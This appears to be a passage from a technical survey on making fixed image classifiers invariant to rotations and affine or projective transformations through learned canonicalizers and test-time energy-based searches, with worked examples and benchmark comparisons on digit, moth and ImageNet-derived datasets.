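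*Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (Panigrahi and Mondal, 2024) replaces the equivariant canonicalizer with an ordinary network trained to score every rotated copy of the image. An extra loss pushes the network's outputs for different rotations apart, so that one copy scores clearly higher than the rest. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 97.2% on both original and quarter-turned images, compared with 97.3% and 69.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. This canonicalizer added 1.3% to Segment Anything's running time, while the equivariant one added 4%. The number of copies grows with the size of the transformation group, so the method is practical for quarter turns but not for a fine grid of affine maps.

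Most of this work concerns a few fixed rotations. Mondal and colleagues also tried continuous rotation of images but found the prior hard to optimise. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* points out that canonicalization can also introduce discontinuities, a limitation that a later section discusses.

### A canonicalizer for affine maps

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Affine Steerable Equivariant Layer for Canonicalization of Neural Networks*, extended the method to rotation, scaling and shear together, using the differential invariants for affine maps from their CVPR 2024 paper. Invariants are the same in every pose, so they can't be used alone to determine it. The new layers therefore multiply them by matrices of image derivatives, which change with the pose. The layers also divide by the largest value of a suitable derivative expression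 over the whole image, instead of its value at each pixel, which avoids most of the divisions by zero that occur in affine invariants.

The network outputs a 2x2 matrix at every pixel, and the canonicalizer chooses the one whose determinant has the largest absolute value. An affine map multiplies all these determinants by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. For example, if the determinants at two points of the digit are 3 and 2 and the image doubles in area, they become 1.5 and 1, and the canonicalizer still chooses the matrix at the first point.

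Li and colleagues trained the canonicalizer by applying known random transformations to MNIST digits and penalising its errors in undoing them. They then connected it to a pretrained ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned on mildly transformed digits. The test used rotations by any angle, scale factors between 0.8 and 1.2 and shears of up to 10°.

| Method | Error on original digits | Error on transformed digits |
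|---|---|---|
| ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 54.22 |
| mild augmentation | 0.45 | 47.28 |
| augmentation with the test transformations | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| canonicalizer and mild augmentation | 0.81 | 1.32 |

The canonicalizer beats full augmentation on both sets, but by only 0.2 points on transformed digits. With rotation and scaling alone, the lead is larger (1.06% error against 1.65%). The canonicalizer also trained on transformed digits, and it received the exact transformation along with each image, which augmentation does not use. The result therefore compares two ways of using transformed training data.

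### Bounded transformations and uncertainty

A spatial transformer that predicts all six affine numbers freely can collapse the image into a line, which leaves the classifier nothing to learn from. Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, prevent this by predicting rotation, shear, scale, shift and reflection separately and limiting their ranges:

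```
angle = λ·π·tanh(m)             between −λπ and λπ
scale = 1 − λ·sigmoid(m)        between 1 − λ and 1
```

Here m is the network's raw output, and λ is chosen separately for each quantity. For the scale, λ is below 1, so the scale can never reach zero and the map always has an inverse. Both axes share one scale factor, so the module cannot represent every affine map.

The module also predicts how uncertain each parameter is. It draws several values of m from a bell-shaped distribution, straightens the image once for each draw and averages the resulting class probabilities. It reuses the early layers of the classifier, a vision transformer, and adds about 2% to the number of trainable parameters.

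The main test used photographs of moths, 200 species from Europe and 675 from Ecuador, under rotation, scaling and shear.

| Method | European moths | Ecuadorian moths |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 90.2 | 61.7 |
| augmentation | 95.1 | 70.7 |
| original spatial transformer | 94.6 | 65.4 |
| log-polar module | 93.8 | 65.6 |
| bounded module, Gaussian | 95.4 | 72.8 |
| bounded module, heavier-tailed distribution | 96.5 | 72.5 |

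All the modules were trained on augmented images. Compared with augmentation alone, adding the original spatial transformer made the classifier worse, by 5.3 points on the Ecuadorian moths. Adding the bounded module improved it by 0.3 to 2.1 points.

A vision transformer fine-tuned on upright digits scored 98.9% on them and 53.0% on rotated ones. Training only the module, with the classifier frozen to isolate the effect of straightening, raised the rotated score to 96.1% and lowered the upright score by about two points. The module did the most harm on the digit 2, but even there it corrected 4,510 of 4,991 errors and made 372 of 4,297 correct answers wrong.

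The evidence from medical images is much weaker. The heavier-tailed version raised accuracy on six of 12 datasets and lowered it on the other six. Schmidt and colleagues noticed that the module sometimes predicted nearly the same correction for every image. Accuracy on chest X-rays rose five points, but the patients were already upright, so straightening probably doesn't explain the gain.

### Re-aligning the training images

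The canonicalization prior assumes that the training images share a standard pose, but real photographs of birds and insects vary in angle and size. *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (Schmidt and Stober, 2025) corrects the training set while the canonicalizer learns. Every few passes through the data, the algorithm applies the canonicalizer's correction to the images with the highest loss and returns them to the training set.

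They prove that the spread of poses shrinks exponentially if the corrections have no systematic bias. Suppose each update re-aligns a share α of the images and leaves those with a fraction β of the original variance. Then

```
new variance  ≈  (1 − α·(1 − β)) · old variance
```

The best settings were α = 1% and an update every five passes. If β is 0.5, each update multiplies the variance by 0.995, and the 20 updates in a training run of 100 passes reduce it by only about 10%. Exponential convergence can therefore be slow, though images with a high loss may be more tilted than average, which would speed up convergence. On a set of 23,929 bird photographs, the algorithm moved only 1.2% of the images in total, so it seems to have moved the same few repeatedly.

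On rotated bird photographs, re-alignment raised the canonicalizer's accuracy to about the level of augmentation. On rotated and rescaled moth images, the re-aligned canonicalizer beat the other canonicalizers and equivariant networks but not augmentation. Schmidt and Stober note that augmentation had the advantage of training on the same transformations as the test, but their canonicalizer was also built for rotation and scaling. Its accuracy on moths was not highest on the untransformed images, a sign that the standard pose had drifted from the original during training.

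## How can a fixed classifier be made invariant by undoing the transformation at test time?

A program can make a fixed classifier invariant by searching the transformed versions of each test image (its orbit) for the one with the lowest energy, meaning the one most like the training data, and classifying that version. This requires only an energy function and a search algorithm, so it works without training a network to straighten images. A perfect search would make the system exactly invariant, but every practical search over affine or projective maps is approximate, so the invariance is approximate too.

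### Why the lowest-energy version gives invariance

Let E(z) be the energy of an image z. Canonicalization by energy minimisation replaces the test image x with

```
canon(x) = the image z in the orbit G·x with the lowest E(z)
```

If this image exists and is unique, the proof of invariance takes three lines:

```
G·(g·x) = G·x                    because g has an inverse in the group
canon(g·x) = canon(x)            because both minimise E over the same set
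f(canon(g·x)) = f(canon(x))      for any classifier f
```

The argument comes from Kaba and colleagues' work on learned canonicalizers. Neither the energy E nor the classifier f needs to have any symmetry. Kim and colleagues point out that the energy doesn't have to be comparable between images either. Adding 100 to the energy of every version of one digit doesn't change which version has the lowest energy. An energy only has to rank the versions of a single image, so it is easier to build than a full model of what digits look like.

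As with trained canonicalizers, invariance alone doesn't make the classifier accurate. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) say accuracy requires that the orbit contain at least one image that resembles the training data, that the energy be lower for such images than for others, and that the classifier do best on them. Lindner and colleagues add that a transformed version of an image can look typical and still be in the wrong pose.

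A program can't try every image in a continuous orbit, so it has to try a finite sample. The second line of the proof then fails, because x and g·x no longer always give the same set of candidates. Suppose the program tries the eight rotations by multiples of 45°. An image that arrives turned by 45° gives the same eight candidates as the upright image. An image turned by 20° gives eight different ones, and the closest to upright is still tilted by 20°.

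Moving downhill from a starting point avoids the grid but can end in a local minimum. For example, suppose a point (u, v) has the convex energy u² + 0.1v. Rotation moves the point around a circle, and on the unit circle the energy at angle θ is cos²θ + 0.1·sin θ. This has a minimum of 0.1 at 90° and a lower one of −0.1 at 270°. A downhill search that starts at 30° stops at 90°. If the same point arrives turned by a further 180°, the search starts at 210° and stops at 270°, so the two versions get different canonical forms. Shumaylov and colleagues explain that even a convex energy generally becomes non-convex as a function of the transformation.

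Several transformations may also tie for the lowest energy. This is harmless if they all produce the same image, as they do for a perfect ring. If they produce different images, the program's choice among them may depend on the input's pose. Shumaylov and colleagues restore invariance in theory by averaging the classifier's output over all the tied images. Some orbits have no minimum, which a later section discusses. On real pixels, resampling and cropping make the orbits of x and g·x slightly different.

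### Averaging predictions or updating weights instead

One can also make a classifier invariant by averaging its output over all transformed copies of the image. For a finite group this is exact, because transforming the image only changes the order of the terms in the average. It needs no energy and no search, but it also counts the predictions for poses in which the classifier is unreliable. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities to the four quarter turns of a 7:

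| Class | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The averaged classifier calls the digit a 4 in every pose. Canonicalization would use only the first column, provided the energy is lowest there.

The full average is undefined for the affine and projective groups because their infinite volume rules out a uniform distribution over all transformations. Test-time augmentation instead averages over a few randomly transformed copies from a chosen range. Kim and colleagues object that the range is chosen by rule of thumb and that the result is not guaranteed to be invariant.

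Other methods change the network at test time instead of undoing the image's transformation. Entropy minimisation adjusts some of the weights to make predictions on the incoming images more decisive. It lowers the entropy, −Σ p·log p, which is 0.67 for the probabilities (0.6, 0.4) and 0.33 for (0.9, 0.1). Test-time training first trains the network on a task that needs no labels, such as predicting the angle of a known rotation applied to the test image, and then classifies the image.

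Weight updates can help with noise, blur or a change of camera, which no geometric transformation can undo. But they don't ensure that all versions of an image get the same label. If the network labels a rotated 7 as a 4, lowering the entropy can increase its confidence in the 4. If the program keeps the new weights for later images, such errors can accumulate, and the network can lose abilities it had before. Schmidt and Stober give these risks as a reason to keep the weights fixed. Canonicalization doesn't change the weights, so a mistake on one image doesn't affect the next.

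### The classifier's own confidence as an energy

The cheapest energy comes from the classifier itself. Write f_y(x) for its logit for class y, the raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. The energy is

```
E(x) = −log Σ exp( f_y(x) )          summing over all classes y
```

The largest logit dominates the sum, so low energy means that at least one class has a high score. With three classes, the logits (8, 1, 0) give an energy of −8.0, and (2, 1.5, 1) give −2.7.

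Schmidt and Stober prefer the energy to the highest class probability as a measure of confidence because classifiers often assign very high probabilities to images unlike any in their training data. Class probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, not on their overall level. For example, the logits (8, 1) and (2, −5) both give the first class a probability of 0.999, but their energies are −8.0 and −2.0.

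The theoretical case for this energy is weak because it assumes that Σ exp(f_y(x)) is proportional to the probability of the image x, which ordinary training doesn't enforce. The usual classification loss depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 50 to all the logits of an image would leave the loss unchanged and lower the energy by 50. Whether the energy is lowest in the right pose therefore has to be tested experimentally.

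Schmidt and Stober found a clear failure on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. When they rotated the test images, the confidence of a classifier trained on the original pictures rose again at 90°. They attribute this to how the pictures are aligned, because a quarter turn strongly activates the filters for horizontal edges. For example, the long vertical edges of a pair of trousers become horizontal. Strong filter responses can raise the logits even if the arrangement of edges looks like nothing in the training set. Confidence also rose when they enlarged pictures until only coarse pixels remained or shrank them until they almost disappeared. A better search makes this problem worse because it is more likely to find a wrong rotation or scale at which confidence is high.

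Their remedy changes the measure in three ways. They average the energy over several passes through the network, each with a random selection of neurons switched off (a technique called Monte Carlo dropout). They then smooth it along the orbit, so that isolated spikes matter less. Finally, they choose the pose where confidence peaks most sharply, not the one where it is highest. With C for the smoothed confidence, the negative of the energy, the sharpness at one angle is

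```
sharpness = 2·C(angle) − C(angle − step) − C(angle + step)
```

The following invented values show how this can help:

| Angle | C one step before | C at the angle | C one step after | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| 90° | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 2 |

Selecting by confidence alone would give 90°, but selecting by sharpness gives the upright pose. (Schmidt and Stober's printed formula has this effect only if its energy term stands for the confidence.) The remedy relies on false peaks being broader than true ones, which is plausible for the clothing images but not guaranteed in general.

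### Energies from other models and stored data

Shumaylov and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress images and rebuild them. The encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution q(z | x) over short codes z, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the training images:

```
bound(x) = average of log p(x | z) over codes z from q(z | x)  −  KL( q(z | x), p(z) )
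```

The first term is high if the decoder can rebuild x accurately. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the image's codes and a standard bell-shaped distribution p(z), penalises unusual codes. An autoencoder trained on upright digits usually rebuilds a sideways 7 badly, so the negative of the bound can serve as the energy.

This energy can be almost flat far from the training data, so it may not guide a search there. Shumaylov and colleagues therefore add a second term, α·R(x), where R is a network trained to output low values for real digits and high values for randomly transformed ones. This term gives the energy a slope along the orbit, but R's training uses transformed digits. The classifier itself was trained only on upright digits, so the experiment still tests a fixed classifier, but it less clearly tests what is possible without any transformed training data. The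 same applies to the best results of Kim and colleagues, who adopted this energy.

Lindner and colleagues tried using about twenty existing scores from out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data, as energies. Distance-based scores worked best on all four of their main datasets, though the best variant differed between datasets. To compute such a score, one first runs the training images through the classifier and stores the features from one of its last layers. The energy of a candidate is the average distance from its features to the k nearest stored ones. Some variants search only among training images of the predicted class, and others measure the distance to the average features of each class.

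Distance can correct misplaced confidence. Suppose a classifier uses two features, the training 7s lie close to (5, 0), and the logit for "7" is the first feature.

| Candidate | Features | Logit for "7" | Distance to the training 7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| upright 7 | (4.8, 0.3) | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| distorted 7 | (9, 6) | 9 | 7.2 |

The distorted version has the higher logit because its features lie far out in the direction of "7". The upright version's features are where those of real 7s are, so selecting by distance picks the upright version instead.

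This approach requires access to training data, which the owner of a downloaded model may not have. The features may also lack information about the pose. If a layer's features were exactly the same in every pose, every candidate would have the same energy. Features in late layers tend to vary less with pose, since classification doesn't require it. Lindner and colleagues found that an energy model trained on features from later layers was less accurate, and they suggest that energies trained on the input images may have an inherent advantage.

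Singhal and colleagues take their energy from foundation models, large networks trained on internet-scale collections of images. Their method, FoCal, combines two scores. CLIP supplies one of them by comparing the picture with a caption for each class:

```
E_CLIP(x) = α·(mean similarity over all captions) − β·(highest similarity)
```

This energy is low when the picture fits one caption much better than the rest. The other energy comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. The program adds random noise to the candidate, has the generator predict that noise, and uses the mean squared error of the prediction as the energy. The generator usually predicts the noise better for pictures like those in its training set. Averaging over 5 to 10 noise levels was usually enough.

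These models encode far more information about photographs than a small classifier does, and the same energy can be used with many classifiers. But the most typical pose on the internet isn't necessarily the pose in a particular classifier's training data. If a hospital stored all its X-rays sideways, a classifier trained on them would do worse on the upright versions that FoCal might select. The CLIP score also needs a list of classes. When Singhal and colleagues applied it to street scenes by day and by night, there was no obvious list, so they used the single caption "street".

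### Searching one kind of transformation at a time

An affine map without shifts has four parameters, and trying 17 values for each would require 83,521 candidates. Inverse Transformation Search (ITS), the method of Schmidt and Stober, avoids this by dealing with rotation, uniform scaling and shear in turn. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

```
h ← identity, best ← 0
for each kind of transformation (rotation, then scaling, then shear):
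    try 17 evenly spaced amounts g and measure the confidence in g·h·x
    if the highest confidence exceeds best:
        h ← g·h for that g, best ← that confidence
classify h·x
```

"Confidence" means the sharpness measure described above. The simplest form of the search is greedy, so an early mistake about the rotation affects every later step. The full method is a tree search that keeps several candidates at each level and expands all of them at the next. With three candidates and three levels, it examines 17 + 51 + 51 = 119 images, compared with 4,913 for a full grid over the same three parameters.

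The candidates must have different predicted labels. Without this rule, they could all be slight variations of one mistake. For instance, a rotated 5 can resemble a 9, and a search that kept only the most confident candidates might keep three versions of the 9. With the rule, the search also keeps the 5, whose confidence can exceed the 9's once the program has also corrected the shear. Schmidt and Stober call this switch a change of mind. Keeping more candidates doesn't always help, because the rule then forces the search to include unlikely labels, and some of these gain confidence at later levels.

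Correcting one kind of transformation at a time is exact only if the transformations commute or the program undoes them in reverse order. Suppose a digit is rotated by 90° and then sheared horizontally by 0.5, so that x becomes x + 0.5y. If the program undoes the rotation first, a vertical shear remains, in which y becomes y − 0.5x. A level that tries only horizontal shears can't remove it. Schmidt and Stober also tested a deeper tree that returns to rotation and scaling after the shear, which may let the program correct such remaining distortions.

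### Gradient descent from many starting points

LieLAC, the method of Shumaylov and colleagues, changes all the parameters together. It keeps a current correction A and improves it by gradient descent in the Lie algebra:

```
for each of several random starting corrections A:
    repeat:
        ξ ← 0
        repeat:  ξ ← ξ − step · (gradient of E(A·exp(−ξ)·x) with respect to ξ)
        A ← A·exp(−ξ)
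use the A with the lowest E(A·x)
```

The inner loop adjusts the infinitesimal transformation ξ by ordinary gradient descent, which works because the Lie algebra is a vector space. The program then multiplies the resulting transformation into A, resets ξ to 0, and repeats.

Restarting solves the problem that some affine maps have no logarithm, because A can be a product of several exponentials. Such products can produce every transformation in the part of a group connected to the identity. For affine maps, that part excludes reflections, so LieLAC can't undo them.

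The gradient is computed by backpropagation through the energy and the image sampler, as in a spatial transformer, so it too may fail to guide the search to a distant pose. Starting from many transformations increases the chance that the search can reach the correct pose from at least one of them. Shumaylov and colleagues report that a fixed number of steps from several starting points was enough in their experiments. Kim and colleagues found that LieLAC was much less accurate on affine digits when the classifier's confidence replaced the autoencoder energy. They suspect that irregularities in the confidence landscape disturb the gradients.

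### Bayesian optimisation

FoCal tries every candidate when there are only a few, such as eight rotations. For continuous transformations it uses Bayesian optimisation, which suits energies that take a lot of computation. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the energies measured so far. The model predicts the energy of each untested transformation, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the tested ones. FoCal then tests the transformation with the greatest expected improvement over the lowest energy found so far, updates the model and repeats.

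Suppose that the lowest energy so far is 2.0 and that two transformations are available:

| Transformation | Predicted energy | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to the best one so far | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| in an unexplored region | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The program tests the second one because, although its predicted energy is worse, its actual energy has a fair chance of being far below 2.0. Later, when the model's predictions for the unexplored regions are less uncertain, the program runs more of its tests near the best point.

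Singhal and colleagues say that this typically finds a good solution in 50 to 100 evaluations. It needs no gradients, so the transformation can be any program that produces a new picture. They also apply FoCal to changes of viewpoint, using a generative model to produce the other views of an object. They acknowledge that the proof of invariance doesn't cover changes of viewpoint, which have no exact inverse because a photograph doesn't show the back of the object.

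### Random search with a final adjustment

Lindner and colleagues compared nine search algorithms under the same budget of 60 evaluations per image. A pass through the network counted as one evaluation, and a pass with a gradient as two. The best algorithm overall was one of the simplest. It draws transformations from a Sobol sequence, a list of points designed to cover a region evenly, and then improves the best of them by gradient descent. For example, 40 transformations from the sequence and 10 gradient steps would use up the budget.

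Random points cover each parameter more finely than a grid does. A grid of 64 points in three dimensions has only four values for each parameter, whereas 64 Sobol points have 64. If the energy depends mostly on the angle, the random search has effectively tried 64 angles and the grid four. The gradient steps then refine the coarse estimate from random sampling.

Lower energy doesn't reliably mean a better pose. Lindner and colleagues rated how close each search came to the lowest known energy on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). On one set of handwritten characters, a method that adjusts one parameter at a time scored 0.22 and plain random search scored 0.46, yet random search led to an accuracy four points higher. The pattern was similar on most of the other datasets. This casts doubt on the energies more than on the searches, because beyond some point a more thorough search may only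 find more wrong poses with low energy. Gradient refinement, however, improved both energy and accuracy, which suggests that the energies are more reliable close to a reasonable pose than over the whole range.

### Sampling the transformation by diffusion

TIED (Transformation-Inverting Energy Diffusion), the method of Kim and colleagues, treats the unknown transformation as a random quantity. The starting assumption is that the test image x arose when an unknown g acted on an ordinary image from the training distribution, and that no g was more likely than another beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability density of each g given x:

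```
p(g | x) = exp( −E(g⁻¹·x) ) · |det J| / Z
```

The constant Z makes the total probability equal to 1. J is the Jacobian matrix of the map from x to g⁻¹·x, and its determinant accounts for how that map stretches volumes in the space of images. Kim and colleagues leave out the determinant to save time and report that this makes hardly any difference. If there were only three possible transformations, with energies of 1, 2 and 5, their probabilities would be 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

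The posterior has the right symmetry. If a further transformation v acts on the image, the probability that belonged to g now belongs to v·g, and the corrected image is the same as before:

```
(v·g)⁻¹·(v·x) = g⁻¹·v⁻¹·v·x = g⁻¹·x
```

Random draws from the exact posterior therefore produce corrected images with the same distribution for every version of x, even if several poses tie for the lowest energy. This is a weaker form of invariance, because two versions of an image can still get different labels by chance.

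Sampling from the posterior is difficult because the energy of a neural network has many narrow dips. TIED smooths them out with noise, multiplying g by a random transformation w built as a product of small random matrix exponentials. Such a product always has an inverse, whereas adding noise to the entries of a matrix could make it flatten the image into a line.

Adding noise blurs the posterior, giving each transformation some of its neighbours' probability. Suppose the posterior has a narrow false peak of height 5 at one angle, with zero on either side, and a broad true peak of heights 3, 4 and 3 at neighbouring angles. Blurring with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ reduces the false peak to 2.5 and the middle of the true peak to 3.5, so the true peak is now higher. TIED starts with strong noise, which leaves only the posterior's broad features, and reduces the noise step by step.

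At each noise level, the program needs the score, the direction in the Lie algebra in which the logarithm of the smoothed posterior rises fastest. It estimates the score from a few random transformations w₁, ..., w_N:

```
score(g) ≈ gradient of  log Σ exp( −E(wᵢ·g⁻¹·x) )          summing over i = 1, ..., N
```

The result is a weighted average of the downhill directions at N nearby transformations, with the most weight on those with low energy. (The full formula also corrects for the difference between left and right Haar measure.) For example, if N = 2 and the energies are 1 and 3, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the energy falls by 10 per radian of further rotation at the first transformation and rises by 4 at the second, the score for rotation is 0.88·10 − 0.12·4 = 8.3. The program can average these directions because it expresses them all in the same Lie algebra. According to Kim and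 colleagues, an earlier method of this kind relied on a notion of distance that the affine and projective groups don't have.

One step of the algorithm moves g along the score and adds fresh noise:

```
g ← g · exp( γ²·score·Δt + γ·√Δt·z )          z = random direction in the Lie algebra
```

Here γ is the current noise strength and Δt is the step size. For affine digits, γ falls from 1 to 0.1 over 50 steps, so Δt = 0.02. When γ is 0.5, a score of 8.3 turns g by 0.25·8.3·0.02 = 0.042 radians, or 2.4°, and the noise typically turns it by about 4° in either direction. Early on, the noise is strong enough to move g out of a poor local minimum. By the end, both the score and noise contributions are small, so g settles.

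Gradually reducing the noise seems to be essential. With the classifier's confidence as the energy, accuracy on affNIST fell from 82.6% to about 60% when Kim and colleagues kept the noise constant at either its highest or its lowest level.

In practice, TIED both samples and minimises, because it runs 64 times for each image and keeps the transformation with the lowest energy. Its score estimate is accurate only when the number of samples, N, is large, but Kim and colleagues used two or four for images. With four, the algorithm as written computes 64·50·4 = 12,800 energy gradients for each image, far more than the 60 evaluations that Lindner and colleagues allowed.

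### Leaving upright images alone

Most images in ordinary use are already close to the training data, and canonicalizing them can only do harm if the classifier would have been right anyway. An imperfect search may tilt or stretch an upright image, and an imperfect energy may reward it for doing so. Lindner and colleagues reduce the damage with two gates:

```
if E(x) ≤ τ:                      classify x                  (selection gate)
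else if E(canon(x)) < E(x):       classify canon(x)           (acceptance gate)
else:                             classify x
```

The selection gate skips the search when the energy of the original image is below a threshold τ, which also saves computation. The acceptance gate rejects any correction that fails to lower the energy, which has the same effect as always including the original image among the candidates. In the experiments, gating preserved most of the accuracy on original images but lost some on transformed images, because those with energy below τ were left uncorrected. τ was chosen using validation images with the same kinds of transformation as the test images, so using the method requires knowing roughly which transformations to expect.

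With the selection gate, the classifier is no longer exactly invariant, even if the search is perfect. Suppose τ is 3 and a 7 has an energy of 1.5 when upright, 2.4 when tilted by 15° and 6 when lying on its side. The program classifies the tilted version as it is but straightens the one on its side first. If the classifier misclassifies the tilted 7, the two versions get different labels.

This gate also needs energies to be comparable across different images, whereas canonicalization only compares versions of the same image. An upright digit in unusual handwriting may have a higher energy than a neatly written one on its side, and a program using a fixed threshold would then transform the wrong digit. Singhal and colleagues suggest a test that avoids this comparison. The program turns the picture 90° in each direction and treats it as upright if both turns raise the energy enough. In a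 preliminary experiment, this test separated upright pictures from rotated ones with 95% accuracy. It needs only two extra candidates for rotation, but an affine or projective version would have to check many more directions.

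## How much accuracy does test-time alignment recover, and what does it cost?

On affNIST, the best test-time search recovers 95% of a digit classifier's lost accuracy when guided by an energy function trained for the purpose, and 62% when guided by the classifier's own confidence. On ImageNet photographs rotated by multiples of 45°, FoCal recovers 55% to 68% of the lost accuracy. Test-time alignment usually lowers accuracy on upright images, and the search takes between about a millisecond and 2.5 seconds per image in the tests below.

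### Five search methods on the same digits

Kim and colleagues ran five search methods on the ResNet18 that scored 99.35% on clean digits. Each method used either the classifier's confidence or LieLAC's autoencoder energy, so the tests included only FoCal's Bayesian optimisation, without CLIP or Stable Diffusion. Langevin sampling follows the energy downhill while adding random noise, but doesn't gradually reduce the noise as TIED does. ITS handles only affine maps.

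| Search | affNIST, confidence | affNIST, autoencoder | homNIST, confidence | homNIST, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55.5 | 55.5 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| ITS | 67.2 | 46.0 | – | – |
| FoCal | 67.0 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 89.7 |
| Langevin | 54.0 | 74.7 | 88.3 | 93.8 |
| LieLAC | 73.8 | 94.4 | 85.9 | 97.4 |
| TIED | 82.6 | 97.0 | 89.8 | 97.4 |

TIED gains 27 points on affNIST but less than two on homNIST when the classifier's confidence is the energy. In four of the 18 combinations, the search lowers accuracy. Two of these are on homNIST, where FoCal and LieLAC lose 1.5 and 2 points with the same energy that gained them 11 and 18 on affNIST.

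The difference in starting accuracy helps to explain this. Let a be the accuracy before the search, r the share of wrong answers that the search corrects, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

```
accuracy after the search  =  a·(1 − b) + (1 − a)·r
the search helps only if      r / b  >  a / (1 − a)
```

To raise accuracy on affNIST, the search must correct wrong answers at more than 1.2 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. The ratio must exceed 7.3 on homNIST and 153 on clean digits. An energy that raises accuracy on badly distorted images can therefore lower it when most images are already easy to classify.

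ITS with the autoencoder energy loses the most accuracy, scoring 9.5 points below the untreated network. This may be because an autoencoder reconstructs a digit badly until its angle, size and position are all roughly right. A search that corrects one of these at a time would then get little guidance from the energy.

With the classifier's confidence, TIED clearly beats LieLAC, by 8.9 points on affNIST and 3.9 on homNIST. With the autoencoder energy, TIED leads by only 2.6 points on affNIST and has no lead on homNIST. Even the 2.6-point lead is doubtful, because Shumaylov and colleagues report 97.2% for LieLAC on affNIST with their own classifier, slightly above TIED's score. LieLAC lowered that classifier's clean accuracy only from 98.5% to 97.9%. Kim and colleagues' table doesn't include clean accuracy for any of the five searches.

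TIED's best scores are also higher than those of affConv and homConv, the equivariant networks in the same table, but about a point lower than those of Mironenco and Forré's networks, which Kim and colleagues do not include.

### Transformed digits in the autoencoder energy

Kim and colleagues write that TIED needs no training or fine-tuning. This is true when TIED uses the classifier's confidence as the energy, which gives a score of 82.6% on affNIST. The 97% results rely on the autoencoder energy, whose regulariser Shumaylov and colleagues trained partly on transformed digits.

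Those results should therefore be compared with augmentation, since anyone who can generate transformed digits to train an energy can also use them to train the classifier. Augmentation reached 98.7% in Lindner and colleagues' tests, which covered rotations by any angle and much stronger scaling than affNIST, and it needs no search at test time. The separate energy's one advantage is that it can be used with any number of classifiers trained on the same digits without changing them. Kim and colleagues always use the autoencoder and the regulariser together, so we can't tell from their scores how much the regulariser contributes.

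They also measured how closely the straightened images resemble the training digits, using the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two sets of images have more similar statistics. For TIED on affNIST, the distance was 0.71 with the autoencoder energy and 5.05 with the classifier's confidence. The classifier is often most confident about images that are still visibly distorted, which fits the confidence failures described earlier.

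### Letters, sketches, clothing and traffic signs

Schmidt and Stober tested ITS on images rotated by any angle and moderately scaled and sheared. It raised a small network's accuracy from 50.2% to 89.8% on MNIST, from 32.0% to 67.1% on traffic signs and from 25.9% to 38.5% on clothing. They made the MNIST test easier by leaving out the digit 9, because it looks like an upside-down 6. Spatial transformers and similar modules reached at most 56.6% on the digits, but they were trained only on upright images here and normally learn from transformed ones. On digits that were only rotated, a network equivariant to quarter turns beat ITS at most angles.

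Lindner and colleagues tested a wider range of transformations and kept all ten digits. The table shows their best training-free method, which uses distance-based scores and about 60 evaluations per image.

| Test set | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.1 | 89.8 |
| EMNIST letters and digits | 64.4 | 56.1 |
| TU Berlin sketches | 34.0 | 28.1 |

The method did better on transformed images than every other training-free method in their comparison, including ITS and averaging over eight transformed copies. Its scores are still 9 to 26 points below those of their augmented networks on the same images. The system is also far from invariant, since its scores differ by five to eight points between the two columns.

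On original images, the method is less accurate than the unmodified classifier on every dataset. It scores 95.1% on MNIST digits and 64.4% on EMNIST characters, compared with 99.2% and 83.2% for the augmented networks. Running the search on every image therefore reduces accuracy far more on EMNIST than on MNIST.

Lindner and colleagues' method uses some knowledge of the test, although they call it zero-shot. They tuned the scores on labelled validation images under the same kinds of transformation, and searched the same range they had drawn the test transformations from. In one experiment on MNIST, with the classifier's confidence as the energy, narrower ranges of scaling and shear worked better than a range wide enough to undo every distortion. A wider search evidently finds more images that have low energy even though they are distorted.

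The search algorithm also affected accuracy. With the same number of evaluations, the best and worst algorithms differed by nearly eight points on each of the three image sets.

How much the gates help depends on the dataset. On MNIST, Lindner and colleagues could keep nearly all the accuracy on original digits and still gain a lot on transformed ones. On the sketches, raising accuracy on transformed images meant losing more accuracy on the originals. Accepting a correction only if it lowered the energy by at least a tenth of its usual range improved this trade-off, but reduced the highest accuracy they could reach on transformed sketches.

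Lindner and colleagues also tried using the energy to switch between two classifiers on EMNIST, the original and one trained on transformed characters. This worked better than gated canonicalization, even when canonicalization used a learned energy. Although they propose canonicalization, they conclude that a second classifier is generally more effective. Their method remains useful when training a second classifier isn't possible.

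### Objects pasted onto new backgrounds

SI-Score is a set of test images made by cutting out ImageNet objects and pasting them onto new backgrounds at different angles, sizes and positions. On the rotated objects, an ordinary ResNet-50 was right 48.0% of the time. Lindner and colleagues tried 17 evenly spaced angles for each picture and compared ways of using them:

| Method | Accuracy of ResNet-50 |
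|---|---|
| no treatment | 48.0 |
| angle with the lowest logit energy | 48.3 |
| average of the predictions at 16 angles | 54.9 |
| angle with the smallest distance to training images | 60.7 |

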